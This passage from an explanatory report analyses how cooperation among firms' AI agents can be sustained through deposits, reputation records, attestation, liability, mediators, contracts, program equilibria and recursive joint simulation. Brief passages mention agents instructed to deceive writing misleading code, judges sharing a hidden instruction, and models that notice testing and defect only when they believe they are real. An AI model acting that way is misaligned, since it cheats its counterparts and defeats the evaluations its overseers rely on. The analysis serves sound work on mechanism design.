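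In Zhang and colleagues' tests of AgentValve, losses stayed within the limit even with 10,000 Sybil identities. Connecting honest strangers is harder. They built a trust network of 1,055 members from past payments between owners of registered agents on Ethereum, and fewer than 2 per cent of the possible client–provider pairs had any route between them. Removing the most important link cut off 12 per cent of the connected pairs. The test was optimistic because it counted every past payment as satisfactory.

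### Privacy, control and exclusion

Information about an agent's owner can build up under a lasting identity even if the identity doesn't include a name. Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could reveal who uses it, and that a thief or a government could obtain the deployer's list of users. Advertisers could also learn a user's preferences from a long-lived agent and try to influence what it buys. Using separate identifiers in separate arenas reduces this risk but weakens the deterrent against cheating, because a firm that cheats in one arena keeps its good reputation in the others. Friedman and Resnick expect people to prefer narrow arenas for sensitive matters, such as support groups for alcoholics.

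Once-only identifiers also concentrate power. Unless competing issuers shared their customer lists, a firm could get an identifier from each, so every arena effectively has one issuer. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the position, fixing the price and response time by contract, and auditing the issuer. These measures limit overcharging, but the issuer can still shut a firm out of the whole arena by wrongly refusing it an identifier. People who run their own agents face a similar risk if services accept IDs only from large deployers. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. But if the service didn't check who was asking, anyone could again get new IDs at will.

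They recommend experimenting with IDs where agents can do the most damage, such as in large financial transactions, and letting agents without IDs use services under tighter limits. Those limits would act much like dues for unidentified newcomers, without shutting them out.

Friedman and Resnick's model gives a rough idea of when identification is worth its cost. When agents stay for many rounds, dues cost each of them about half of what it could gain from one defection. If cheating on a typical order gains $1, a perfect identity system saves each agent about 50 cents in dues, which is less than the cost of checking a passport. If cheating gains $10,000, it saves about $5,000. The case for identification is strongest for agents that make one trade and disappear. Dues don't work for them, so cooperation may depend on tying their identities to a lasting principal.

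## Deposits, saleable reputations and shared records

An agent that makes one trade and disappears still has something to lose if it hands over money before it trades. Suppose each agent in the running example leaves a deposit B with a third party, which keeps the money if it concludes that the agent sent unchecked data. It reaches that conclusion with probability q after a defection and ε after honest play. The verdict comes with a delay, so money lost then counts only d times as much as money lost today. Defecting gains the agent 1 at once and raises its expected loss by d(q − ε)B, so the deposit deters defection if

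d(q − ε)B ≥ 1, or B ≥ 1/[d(q − ε)].

With q = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and d = 0.9, B must be at least about 2.8, even if the two agents never meet again. An honest agent expects to lose dεB, or 0.25, through wrong verdicts. This leaves it with 1.75, more than the 1 it gets from mutual defection.

Deposits quickly become unattractive as wrong verdicts become more common. If ε rises to 0.2, B must be about 3.7 and an honest agent expects to lose 0.67. At ε = 0.25 it expects to lose 1, which is the entire gain from cooperation. Paying lost deposits to the other agent would avoid an overall loss, as with fines, but each agent could then gain 2.8 from a successful false complaint.

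A deposit also has to matter to the AI instance that chooses the action. The money belongs to firm A, and the instance may have stopped running before the verdict arrives. If the instance gives the firm's later losses a weight of only 0.1, the deposit must be ten times as large as it would be at full weight, and if it gives them no weight, no deposit is large enough.

### The cost of locking up money

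*AgentCity* (2026), a proposed design for economies of autonomous agents, calculates deposits with a similar formula. It divides the value at risk by the product of the probability of detection and the share of the deposit that an offender loses. For a high-risk task worth $100,000, an agent would have to lock up about $376,000 for hours or days. The proposal recommends tripling the calculated minimum, partly because the estimated probability of detection may be wrong.

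It also suggests that agents with little capital could pool their deposits. But if ten agents each contribute a tenth of B, an offender loses only a tenth of B and the other nine lose the rest. Pooling then weakens deterrence unless the members can watch one another and expel cheats.

Deposits can be much smaller when an agent also has a reputation to protect. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, an agent can steal 70 per cent of what clients entrust to it or earn a 6 per cent fee by working honestly. Suppose an agent that steals always loses its deposit, and locking up the money costs 3 per cent of the deposit per round. An agent that disappears after one order must then deposit about 66 per cent of the order's value to be kept honest. For an agent that stays in business, with a δ of 0.9 and a restart cost of 0.05, a deposit of only about 8 per cent is enough at any volume, provided its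 record changes slowly.

Larger deposits burden honest agents too. Gatta and colleagues prove that when the required deposit rises, honest agents never spend more on quality and may spend less, because locked-up money makes extra business less profitable. With a 66 per cent deposit, honest work becomes unprofitable if locking up the money costs more than about 9 per cent of the deposit per round.

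### Who decides that an agent has cheated?

A program can check whether a file arrived on time, but somebody usually has to judge whether the work was good. Under ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from February 2026, a client puts the payment for a job in escrow, where neither side can spend it. The provider submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the payment or refund it. The risk of losing this payment won't deter a provider from stealing something more valuable. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests adding a penalty proportional to the severity of the violation, or letting agents deposit computing time instead of money, but leaves the detailed design to later work.

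The judge is also a player and may gain from cheating. In the example above, an agent that bribes the judge in advance keeps the gain of 1 from defecting and avoids the 0.25 that honest agents expect to lose, so it would pay a bribe of up to 1.25. A judge that keeps the deposits of innocent agents can take 2.8 from each, so larger deposits make corruption more profitable.

Suppose a judge handles 100 deposits per round, earns a fee of 0.01 on each and has a δ of 0.95. Its future fees are worth 19, which is enough to deter it from stealing one deposit but not from stealing all 100 at once for a gain of about 278. Deterring the larger theft would require a fee of about 0.15 per deposit.

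Another safeguard is to have several judges vote on each decision. If a tenth of all judges are corrupt, a randomly chosen panel of three has a corrupt majority only about 3 per cent of the time. But this assumes that judges fail independently, and three judges that run on the same model may make the same mistake or follow the same hidden instruction.

### Selling a good name

A good reputation can work like a deposit if its owner can sell it. Under the dues rule, with a tenth of agents leaving each round, a newcomer would pay up to about 1.11 for an established account because it could then skip its dues. An agent in its last round gains only 1 by defecting, and defecting would make its account worthless, so it does better to cooperate and sell the account, provided that the buyer pays promptly. The buyer also has a reason to cooperate, since cheating would make the account it bought worthless.

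Tadelis (2002), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, studies how being able to sell a business's name affects owners approaching retirement. Sellers work for two periods, and clients pay in advance and know only the track record attached to a seller's name. Sellers in their last period have no reason to make an effort unless they can sell their name. If they can, a success raises the name's price by as much as it would raise a continuing seller's future income, so older and younger sellers have the same incentive to make an effort.

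Clients can infer less from a name, however, if owners sell names secretly. Suppose half of all sellers are good and succeed 80 per cent of the time, while the others currently make no effort and always fail. Sellers that fail take a new name. A success is worth 1 to clients, who pay what they expect the work to be worth. Tadelis's formulas then give these results:

| | No sales | Secret sales |
|---|---|---|
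| **Chance that a seller with a successful name is good** | 100 per cent | 75 per cent |
| **Price of work under a successful name** | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **Price of work under a new name** | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| **Value of a success to a continuing seller** | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| **Value of a success to a retiring seller** | 0 | 0.33 |

The table assumes that good and bad sellers are equally likely to buy successful names. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) shows that there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. A good seller can earn a good record through its own work, but a bad seller has to buy one. The problem is worse when a good name brings large orders. With the fees and theft rate of Gatta and colleagues and a δ of 0.9, a name that attracts orders of 1 per round is worth about 0.6 to an honest buyer. A buyer that steals the first order gets 0.7, so it can outbid the honest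 one.

Making sales public may not solve this, because Tadelis finds that the market for names can then collapse. Hakenes and Peitz (2006) are more hopeful in *Observable Reputation Trading*, which models the sale of doctors' practices when patients see that the doctor has changed. A good new doctor keeps the valuable patients, while a bad one soon loses many of them, so good doctors pay more for a good practice and patients are right to stay. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, also finds that competent buyers can set themselves apart when clients see the sale.

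This reassuring result depends on the buyer of a reputation earning money from it slowly. A dentist can't collect ten years of fees at the first appointment, but an agent that inherits an excellent record might steal a very large first order.

When a firm replaces its agent's model, the successor inherits the record without a sale. The record's value gives the old model's last instance a reason to behave well if that instance cares about the firm's future income. Two other safeguards work only if the firm announces the change. Partners can limit the successor to small orders until it has shown how it behaves, and a firm that expects this scrutiny has a reason to choose a successor that will keep its customers.

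### What a record must contain

Inherited or not, a record can support cooperation only if it contains the right information. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, distinguish records by the information that updates them:

| Type of record | Information that updates it | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| **First-order** | The agent's own action | "Defected" |
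| **Second-order** | Also the partner's action | "Defected, and so did its partner" |
| **Interdependent** | Also the partner's record | "Defected against a known cheat" |

Biologists use the terms slightly differently and often call a record second-order if it takes account of the partner's reputation.

First-order records fail in the running example because they give an agent no reason to treat good and bad partners differently. Cooperating lowers an agent's current payoff by 1 and has the same effect on its record whether its partner cooperates or defects. Let R be the future value of that effect. If R is above 1, the agent prefers to cooperate with everyone, including known cheats. Nobody then punishes a bad record, so R can't be above 1. If R is below 1, the agent defects against everyone. It can treat good and bad partners differently only if R is exactly 1, which makes it indifferent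 between cooperating and defecting.

*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) shows that first-order records can sustain cooperation if an agent gives up more by cooperating with a defector than by cooperating with a cooperator. Agents then cooperate only when both partners have fewer than some fixed number of recorded defections. Suppose a lone defector gets 2.5 instead of 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1.5 instead of 0. If agents live long and recording errors are rare, this rule can keep up to about 71 per cent of them cooperating.

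Their 2021 article finds that more elaborate rules can achieve almost complete cooperation in some games of this kind. When the loss from cooperating alone is large enough, some agents may have to cooperate even with partners that are about to defect. This stops too many agents from getting permanently bad records.

In the running example, the record has to distinguish cheating from justified punishment. The standing norm does this with a recursive definition. *Tit for Tattling* (2022) describes an agent as in good standing if it cooperated, or if it defected against an agent in bad standing. Agents cooperate only with partners in good standing. An agent that meets a cheat can therefore defect, get 1 instead of 0 and stay in good standing. Under image scoring, the simplest first-order norm, the same defection would damage its record.

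This protection for punishers makes the threat credible in the proofs. Clark and colleagues use a similar plan to prove a folk theorem for second-order records. Two agents in good standing cooperate, and both agents defect if either is in bad standing. If an agent in good standing defects while its partner cooperates, the record shows that the partner was also in good standing and that the defection was a violation. If both defect, the defection counts as justified. An offender can return to good standing after enough rounds of punishment, so it has a reason to accept the punishment. The record doesn't need to include the partner's history.

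*A second-order stability analysis for the continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2022) reports that under all eight cooperative norms known to withstand every alternative way of behaving, a well-regarded player can defect against a badly regarded one without losing its good standing. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains that under one of these norms, anything an agent does to a partner in bad standing counts as good. Under a stricter one, stern judging, cooperating with such a partner counts as bad, which would make it harder for copies of a model to spare one another punishment.

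Under the standing norm, an agent's standing depends on its partner's standing, which depends on the standing of the partner's earlier partners, and so on. Agents that rely on gossip may be unable to trace this chain. A platform can avoid the problem by recording, for every exchange, the two agents' persistent identifiers, their actions and their standing before they acted.

*Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) notes that norms that use more information may be more vulnerable to errors. If firm B's agent wrongly believes that a partner is in bad standing, it defects, and agents with correct information then lower the standing of firm B's agent. A shared record prevents such disagreements, but it spreads the platform's errors to everyone. Since fuller histories seemed to confuse language models in CoopEval, a platform might do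 better to calculate each agent's standing itself and show partners only the result.

Existing marketplaces differ in how much context they provide. Clark and colleagues describe eBay and Amazon Marketplace as first-order systems. Airbnb users can also look up the feedback that a person's past partners left about others, which helps them judge whether a complaint was fair.

### Making actions visible

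A record of actions is useless if nobody knows what the agents did. Each of these methods addresses a different part of that problem:

| Method | Problem it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed logs** | A firm denies an action or alters its record | The entry was false from the start |
| **Attested execution** | Partners can't see whether an agent did the work | The program worked on false inputs |
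| **Third-party audit** | The evidence contains business secrets | The auditor misses or hides something |
| **Incident reports** | Rare failures are scattered among many partners | Nobody reports a failure |

With a signed log, firm A's agent adds a digital signature to everything it sends, so the firm can't later deny sending it. Each entry also contains a short code calculated from the previous entry. If firm B's agent keeps the latest code, firm A can't secretly change or delete an earlier entry. But the log doesn't prove that an entry such as "data checked" is true.

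Attested execution can provide better evidence. A protected part of a computer's processor signs a statement identifying the program it ran, so firm B can confirm that the checking program processed this batch of data. Suppose this raises the probability of catching a defection from 0.5 to 0.95 and lowers the probability of a wrong verdict from 0.1 to 0.01. The deposit needed falls from 2.8 to about 1.2, and an honest agent's expected loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.01.

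An auditor can inspect private logs and publish only a verdict. If it checks one exchange in 20 and never makes a mistake, a deposit of about 22 deters defection. More frequent audits cost more but allow smaller deposits. An auditor that depends on the audited firm for its income has the same temptations as any other judge.

Incident reports can show whether a failure is specific to one firm or common to every agent built on the same model. But a firm that reports honestly may lose customers. If it would lose 1 unit by reporting an incident, and others have a one-in-four chance of discovering a hidden one, the penalty for hiding it has to be at least 4 units.

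Some of the infrastructure for these methods exists. Gatta and colleagues describe the ERC-8004 standard's Validation Registry, which can hold cryptographic proofs and hardware-backed attestations about an agent. They also describe x402, a payment system launched in May 2025 that lets agents buy data and computing over the web. Its payment records can help show that a reviewer was a customer, but not that the work was good. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists methods for evaluating multi-agent systems among the gaps that researchers still have to fill.

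### Making the principal liable

Legal liability can replace a deposit without locking up any money, because the principal pays only after something goes wrong. In the running example, a cheated agent gets 0 instead of 2, so firm A would owe it damages of 2, twice what the firm gained by cheating. With d = 0.9 and no wrongful judgments, damages of 2 deter cheating if the victim wins compensation at least 56 per cent of the time. If only one victim in 20 wins compensation, damages must be about 22, or 11 times the harm. Liability is therefore a weak deterrent for small trades, where victims will rarely sue because going to court costs more than they could recover.

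Legal liability also works only against principals that victims can find and that have enough money to pay. Gatta and colleagues point out that a conventional firm may face legal claims after misconduct, whereas the controller of an anonymous agent can abandon it with few consequences. Even an identified firm can be a shell company with almost no assets. If such a firm runs 1,000 agents, it could cheat 1,000 partners on the same day and owe far more than it owns. Requiring it to post a deposit or buy insurance would restore some of the deterrent.

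The rules also have to specify who pays when an attacker hijacks an agent. Charging the principal encourages it to take precautions, as punishing its agent does. But if the weakness is in the model, the provider may be the only party able to fix it. In that case, charging the principal won't prevent the next attack unless the principal can recover the cost from the provider or switch to another model.

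## Cooperation without repetition

Deposits and liability impose a loss on an agent after it has cheated. Two agents that will never meet again can also change the encounter before either acts. They can hand their decisions to a mediator, arrange payments that depend on their actions, inspect the programs that will make the decisions, or watch simulations of the encounter. None of these arrangements requires the agents to be patient or to keep a lasting identity, but each depends on other conditions that can fail.

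### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its decision. Suppose a data exchange offers to handle the trade in the running example and publishes its rule in advance. If both agents delegate, it sends checked data on behalf of both. If only one delegates, it sends unchecked data on that agent's behalf. An agent then has three options, with these payoffs:

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
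|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Even for an agent with a δ of 0, delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent also delegates. The exchange must defect on behalf of a lone delegator, because if it cooperated, the other agent could stay out, defect and get 3.

A mediator doesn't have to detect cheating, because it takes the action itself. But it must fully control that action. If firm A still supplied the file, its agent could delegate and then hand over unchecked data, so the exchange would have to run the checks. Both firms must also trust the exchange to follow its published rule. Firm A would gain 1 if the exchange secretly defected for it while cooperating for firm B, so firm A might offer the exchange a bribe.

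Large groups are harder to mediate. In the three-player public goods game, a mediator can contribute for everyone only if all three delegate. If it also contributed when just two delegated, the third player would get 2 by staying out but only 1.5 by joining. Under this rule, one faulty agent stops all cooperation. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, all delegate in fewer than one attempt in 20,000.

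### Contracts

A contract leaves the actions to the agents and changes what they earn. Suppose both firms agree that an agent that defects pays the other 1.5:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 has this effect, and the payments cancel out if both defect.

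A contract that makes defectors pay needs an enforcer that can detect who defected and collect the money, such as a court, a platform that holds funds from both firms, or a program on a blockchain. Contracts therefore don't solve the monitoring problem. If reports are noisy, the payment has to be as large as the fine in the repeated game, although agents no longer have to be made to pay it by the threat of ending the relationship.

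Both sides should also have to accept the contract before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Jackson and Wilkie that cooperation can fail in a prisoner's dilemma when each player commits to payments without the other's agreement.

Contracts can also divide payoffs in ways that repetition can't. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, a player can give up 1 to take an action worth 10 to the other player. If the other player promises 5 in return, both are better off. Repeating the game without payments could never give the first player 5, because none of its own payoffs exceeds 1. This flexibility also allows lopsided deals. In CoopEval, where full cooperation has a payoff of 1, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56, partly because Claude was sometimes too generous.

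Tewolde and colleagues prove that if an outcome gives every player more than some equilibrium of the single round does, a suitable mediator or contract can make that outcome a subgame perfect equilibrium. Unlike their results for repeated play, this one needs no minimum δ. In their experiments, the models had to write the rules themselves and vote on them. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating to a proposed mediator was an equilibrium 80 to 89 per cent of the time. One good proposal was often enough, because the agents played only under the winning one. GPT-4o and Qwen frequently failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was a good one, which helps explain why contracts scored higher than mediators. Both scored higher than repeated play with a fixed partner.

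### Programs that inspect each other

Now suppose each firm submits a program to make its decision, and each program receives the other's code before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither firm would gain by submitting a different one. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the simplest cooperative example, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both firms submit this program, each gets 2. If one firm submits anything else, the other firm's program defects, and the firm that switched gets at most 1.

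Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such games in 2004. Programs that compare code can support any payoffs that players can reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least its minmax payoff. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) that these equilibria are brittle. If two communities write slightly different versions of the same cooperative program, the versions defect against each other. Firms in different businesses may also need different code.

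Other researchers proposed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. These programs can cooperate even if their code differs, but proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible.

Simulating the other program is more robust because programs that behave alike get the same treatment. Oesterheld's ϵGroundedFairBot (2019) cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its choice. The chance of cooperating immediately stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If ε is 0.01, they run 99 nested simulations on average. The deepest one cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice.

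If firm A instead submits a program that defects with probability r, it gains r on average from defecting. Firm B's program simulates a defection, and therefore defects, with probability (1 − ε)r, so firm A loses 2(1 − ε)r on average. Firm A doesn't gain from defecting overall if 1 − ε is at least 1/2. This is the same threshold as for grim trigger, with the probability of running a simulation, 1 − ε, in place of δ.

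Sometimes only one side needs to simulate. In the trust game, if the first player runs the second player's program once and invests if it shares, the second player can still gain by occasionally keeping the money. The simulation and the real run are separate random draws, so a program that keeps the money one time in eight averages 10.125, slightly more than the 10 it would get by always sharing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves a similar game by having the first player simulate twice and invest only if both runs turn out well. With two simulations and the payoffs here, any chance of keeping the money lowers the second player's average.

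Oesterheld's program doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the simulations usually never finish. A program that simulates only one opponent may be unable to distinguish a defection that cheats from one that punishes the third player.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems with a shared list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.004 and ε is 0.01, the count is three. The program then simulates all the players three times, first with the first three numbers removed, then the first two, then only the first. The simulated programs count in the same way on their shorter lists, so they behave as if they were in rounds one, two and three. The original program now has a three-round history and can apply an ordinary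 strategy such as grim trigger.

With shared randomness, a full folk theorem holds for these programs with any number of players. The programs repeat many simulations, so they must store the results to keep the expected running time finite. Without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs of the kind Cooper and colleagues study can support every payoff in Tennenholtz's theorem. A program can tie its defections to its own random numbers, and the others may punish it in the wrong encounters or miss the defection. Cooper and colleagues prove that the lack of shared randomness doesn't matter when each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoffs, whatever the others do. The running example has this property, since cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

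### Can agents read a neural network?

People can't read a language model's weights to tell whether it will cooperate. The model could instead write a short program and let that program decide. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models understand such programs. They gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to classify.

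Newer models may do better, but the test covers only half of what an agent needs to know. A program that always cooperates and one that plays grim trigger both pass, although only grim trigger punishes defection.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running on Kimi K2 write programs for ten successive matches, with access to the opponent's previous program. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, they soon settled on simple versions of tit-for-tat that responded to past moves instead. This is evidence that models can write reciprocal strategies, but it is weak evidence about cooperation in a single encounter because each match lasted ten rounds. Agents instructed to deceive sometimes wrote code designed to mislead its reader. Earlier work cited in the study found that reinforcement learners that could see each other's policies still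 failed to learn cooperation.

Firm B, or a third party, could simulate firm A's model without understanding its weights by running it with the same instructions and settings. But firm A might have to reveal confidential instructions, and its provider might have to allow the test. Firm B also needs assurance that the program it tested is the one that will act. Attested execution could help, as long as firm A can't override the program's decision afterwards.

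### Recursive joint simulation

Two agents can watch a shared simulation of their encounter instead of simulating each other separately. A single simulation isn't enough to sustain cooperation, because an agent that has watched one knows that it isn't simulated itself and that nobody will respond to its choice, so it defects. The simulated agents can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

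Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, solve this problem by giving the simulated agents access to simulations too:

1. Before the real pair acts, a device tries to simulate the encounter. It succeeds with probability p, for example 0.99.
2. The simulated pair has the same device, which may produce another simulation inside the first, and so on until an attempt fails.
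3. The deepest pair acts without having seen a simulation.
4. The pair above sees that outcome and acts. Each higher pair sees everything that happened below it, until the real pair acts.
5. Only the real pair's actions produce payoffs.

Suppose all the agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent that has watched seven cooperative simulations doesn't know whether it is real or part of an eighth. The probability that it is real is 1 − p, however many simulations it has watched. If it defects and is real, it gets 3. If it is simulated, every pair above it defects, and its real counterpart gets 1. Defecting is therefore worth

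3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p,

compared with 2 for cooperating. Cooperation is at least as good if p is 1/2 or more, exactly as with δ in the repeated game. At p = 0.99, defecting is worth only 1.02.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this match holds in general. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and the real encounter to the last. In a repeated game with discount factor p, round k contributes a share pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p) of the average payoff, which is also the probability here that the real encounter comes kth in the sequence. The folk theorem therefore also holds here, for any number of players. Cooperation needn't use much computing power, since at p = 0.6 the device runs only 1.5 simulations on average.

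A fixed limit on the number of simulations brings back the known last round. If the device never runs more than three simulations, an agent that has watched three knows it is real and defects, so cooperation unravels down to the deepest pair.

The agents must also care about the real outcome, even when they are simulated, because an instance that pursues only its own score inside the simulation would defect. The agents don't have to accept a disputed decision theory, as they might when cooperating with copies, because the pairs above observe a defection. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should estimate its chance of being one of several indistinguishable copies. Kovarik and colleagues show that most proposed methods give the same answer here, because each agent knows how many simulations are below it when it acts.

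The hardest condition to meet is that no agent can tell a simulation from reality. If real agents recognise that they are real with probability u, they can defect when they do and cooperate otherwise. No simulation would show this defection, so nobody would punish it. If both agents follow this strategy, each gets an average payoff of 2 − u. Models that notice when they are being tested could cause this failure.

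Kovarik and colleagues give an example in which the condition is easy to meet. Two donors each submit a program to a trusted third party, which can donate up to $100,000 on each donor's behalf. The programs see only the amounts chosen in earlier simulations, so they cannot distinguish the real run from a simulated one. If the programs instead donated directly from the donors' bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banking systems. Similarly, for agents that trade data using live prices and outside tools, it would have to copy those prices and tools.

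### What each arrangement requires

| | What deters defection | What both firms must trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediator** | It defects for an agent whose partner doesn't delegate | It follows its rule and controls the actions |
| **Contract** | The defector pays | The enforcer judges correctly and can collect |
| **Program equilibrium** | The other program detects a plan to defect | The program they inspected is the one that acts |
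| **Recursive joint simulation** | Every pair above sees the defection | The simulations are accurate and look real to the agents |

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all four arrangements. Both agents can refuse to delegate, reject the contract, submit programs that always defect, or ignore what they see in simulations. But cooperation is less risky under these arrangements than in many repeated games. An agent loses nothing by delegating if the other agent refuses, or by accepting a contract that takes effect only if both sides sign. With an ε of 0.01, ϵGroundedFairBot loses only 0.01 on average against a program that always defects. Designers can choose ε or p, whereas δ in a repeated game depends largely on circumstances.

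Unfair equilibria are harder to rule out. Kovarik and colleagues note that agents in nested simulations could use grim trigger to enforce a plan in which one agent must accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. The researchers expect firms to use such a device only if each firm gains by it, since each must agree to submit its agent. But one firm could still take nearly all the gains, as in the repeated game.

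Two firms that both want to cooperate can also disagree about which mediator, contract or program to use. In the format game, each would prefer a mediator that always picks its own format. CoopEval broke tied votes at random, which would work like the coin flip between formats. But firms with different standards of fairness could still reject a random choice.
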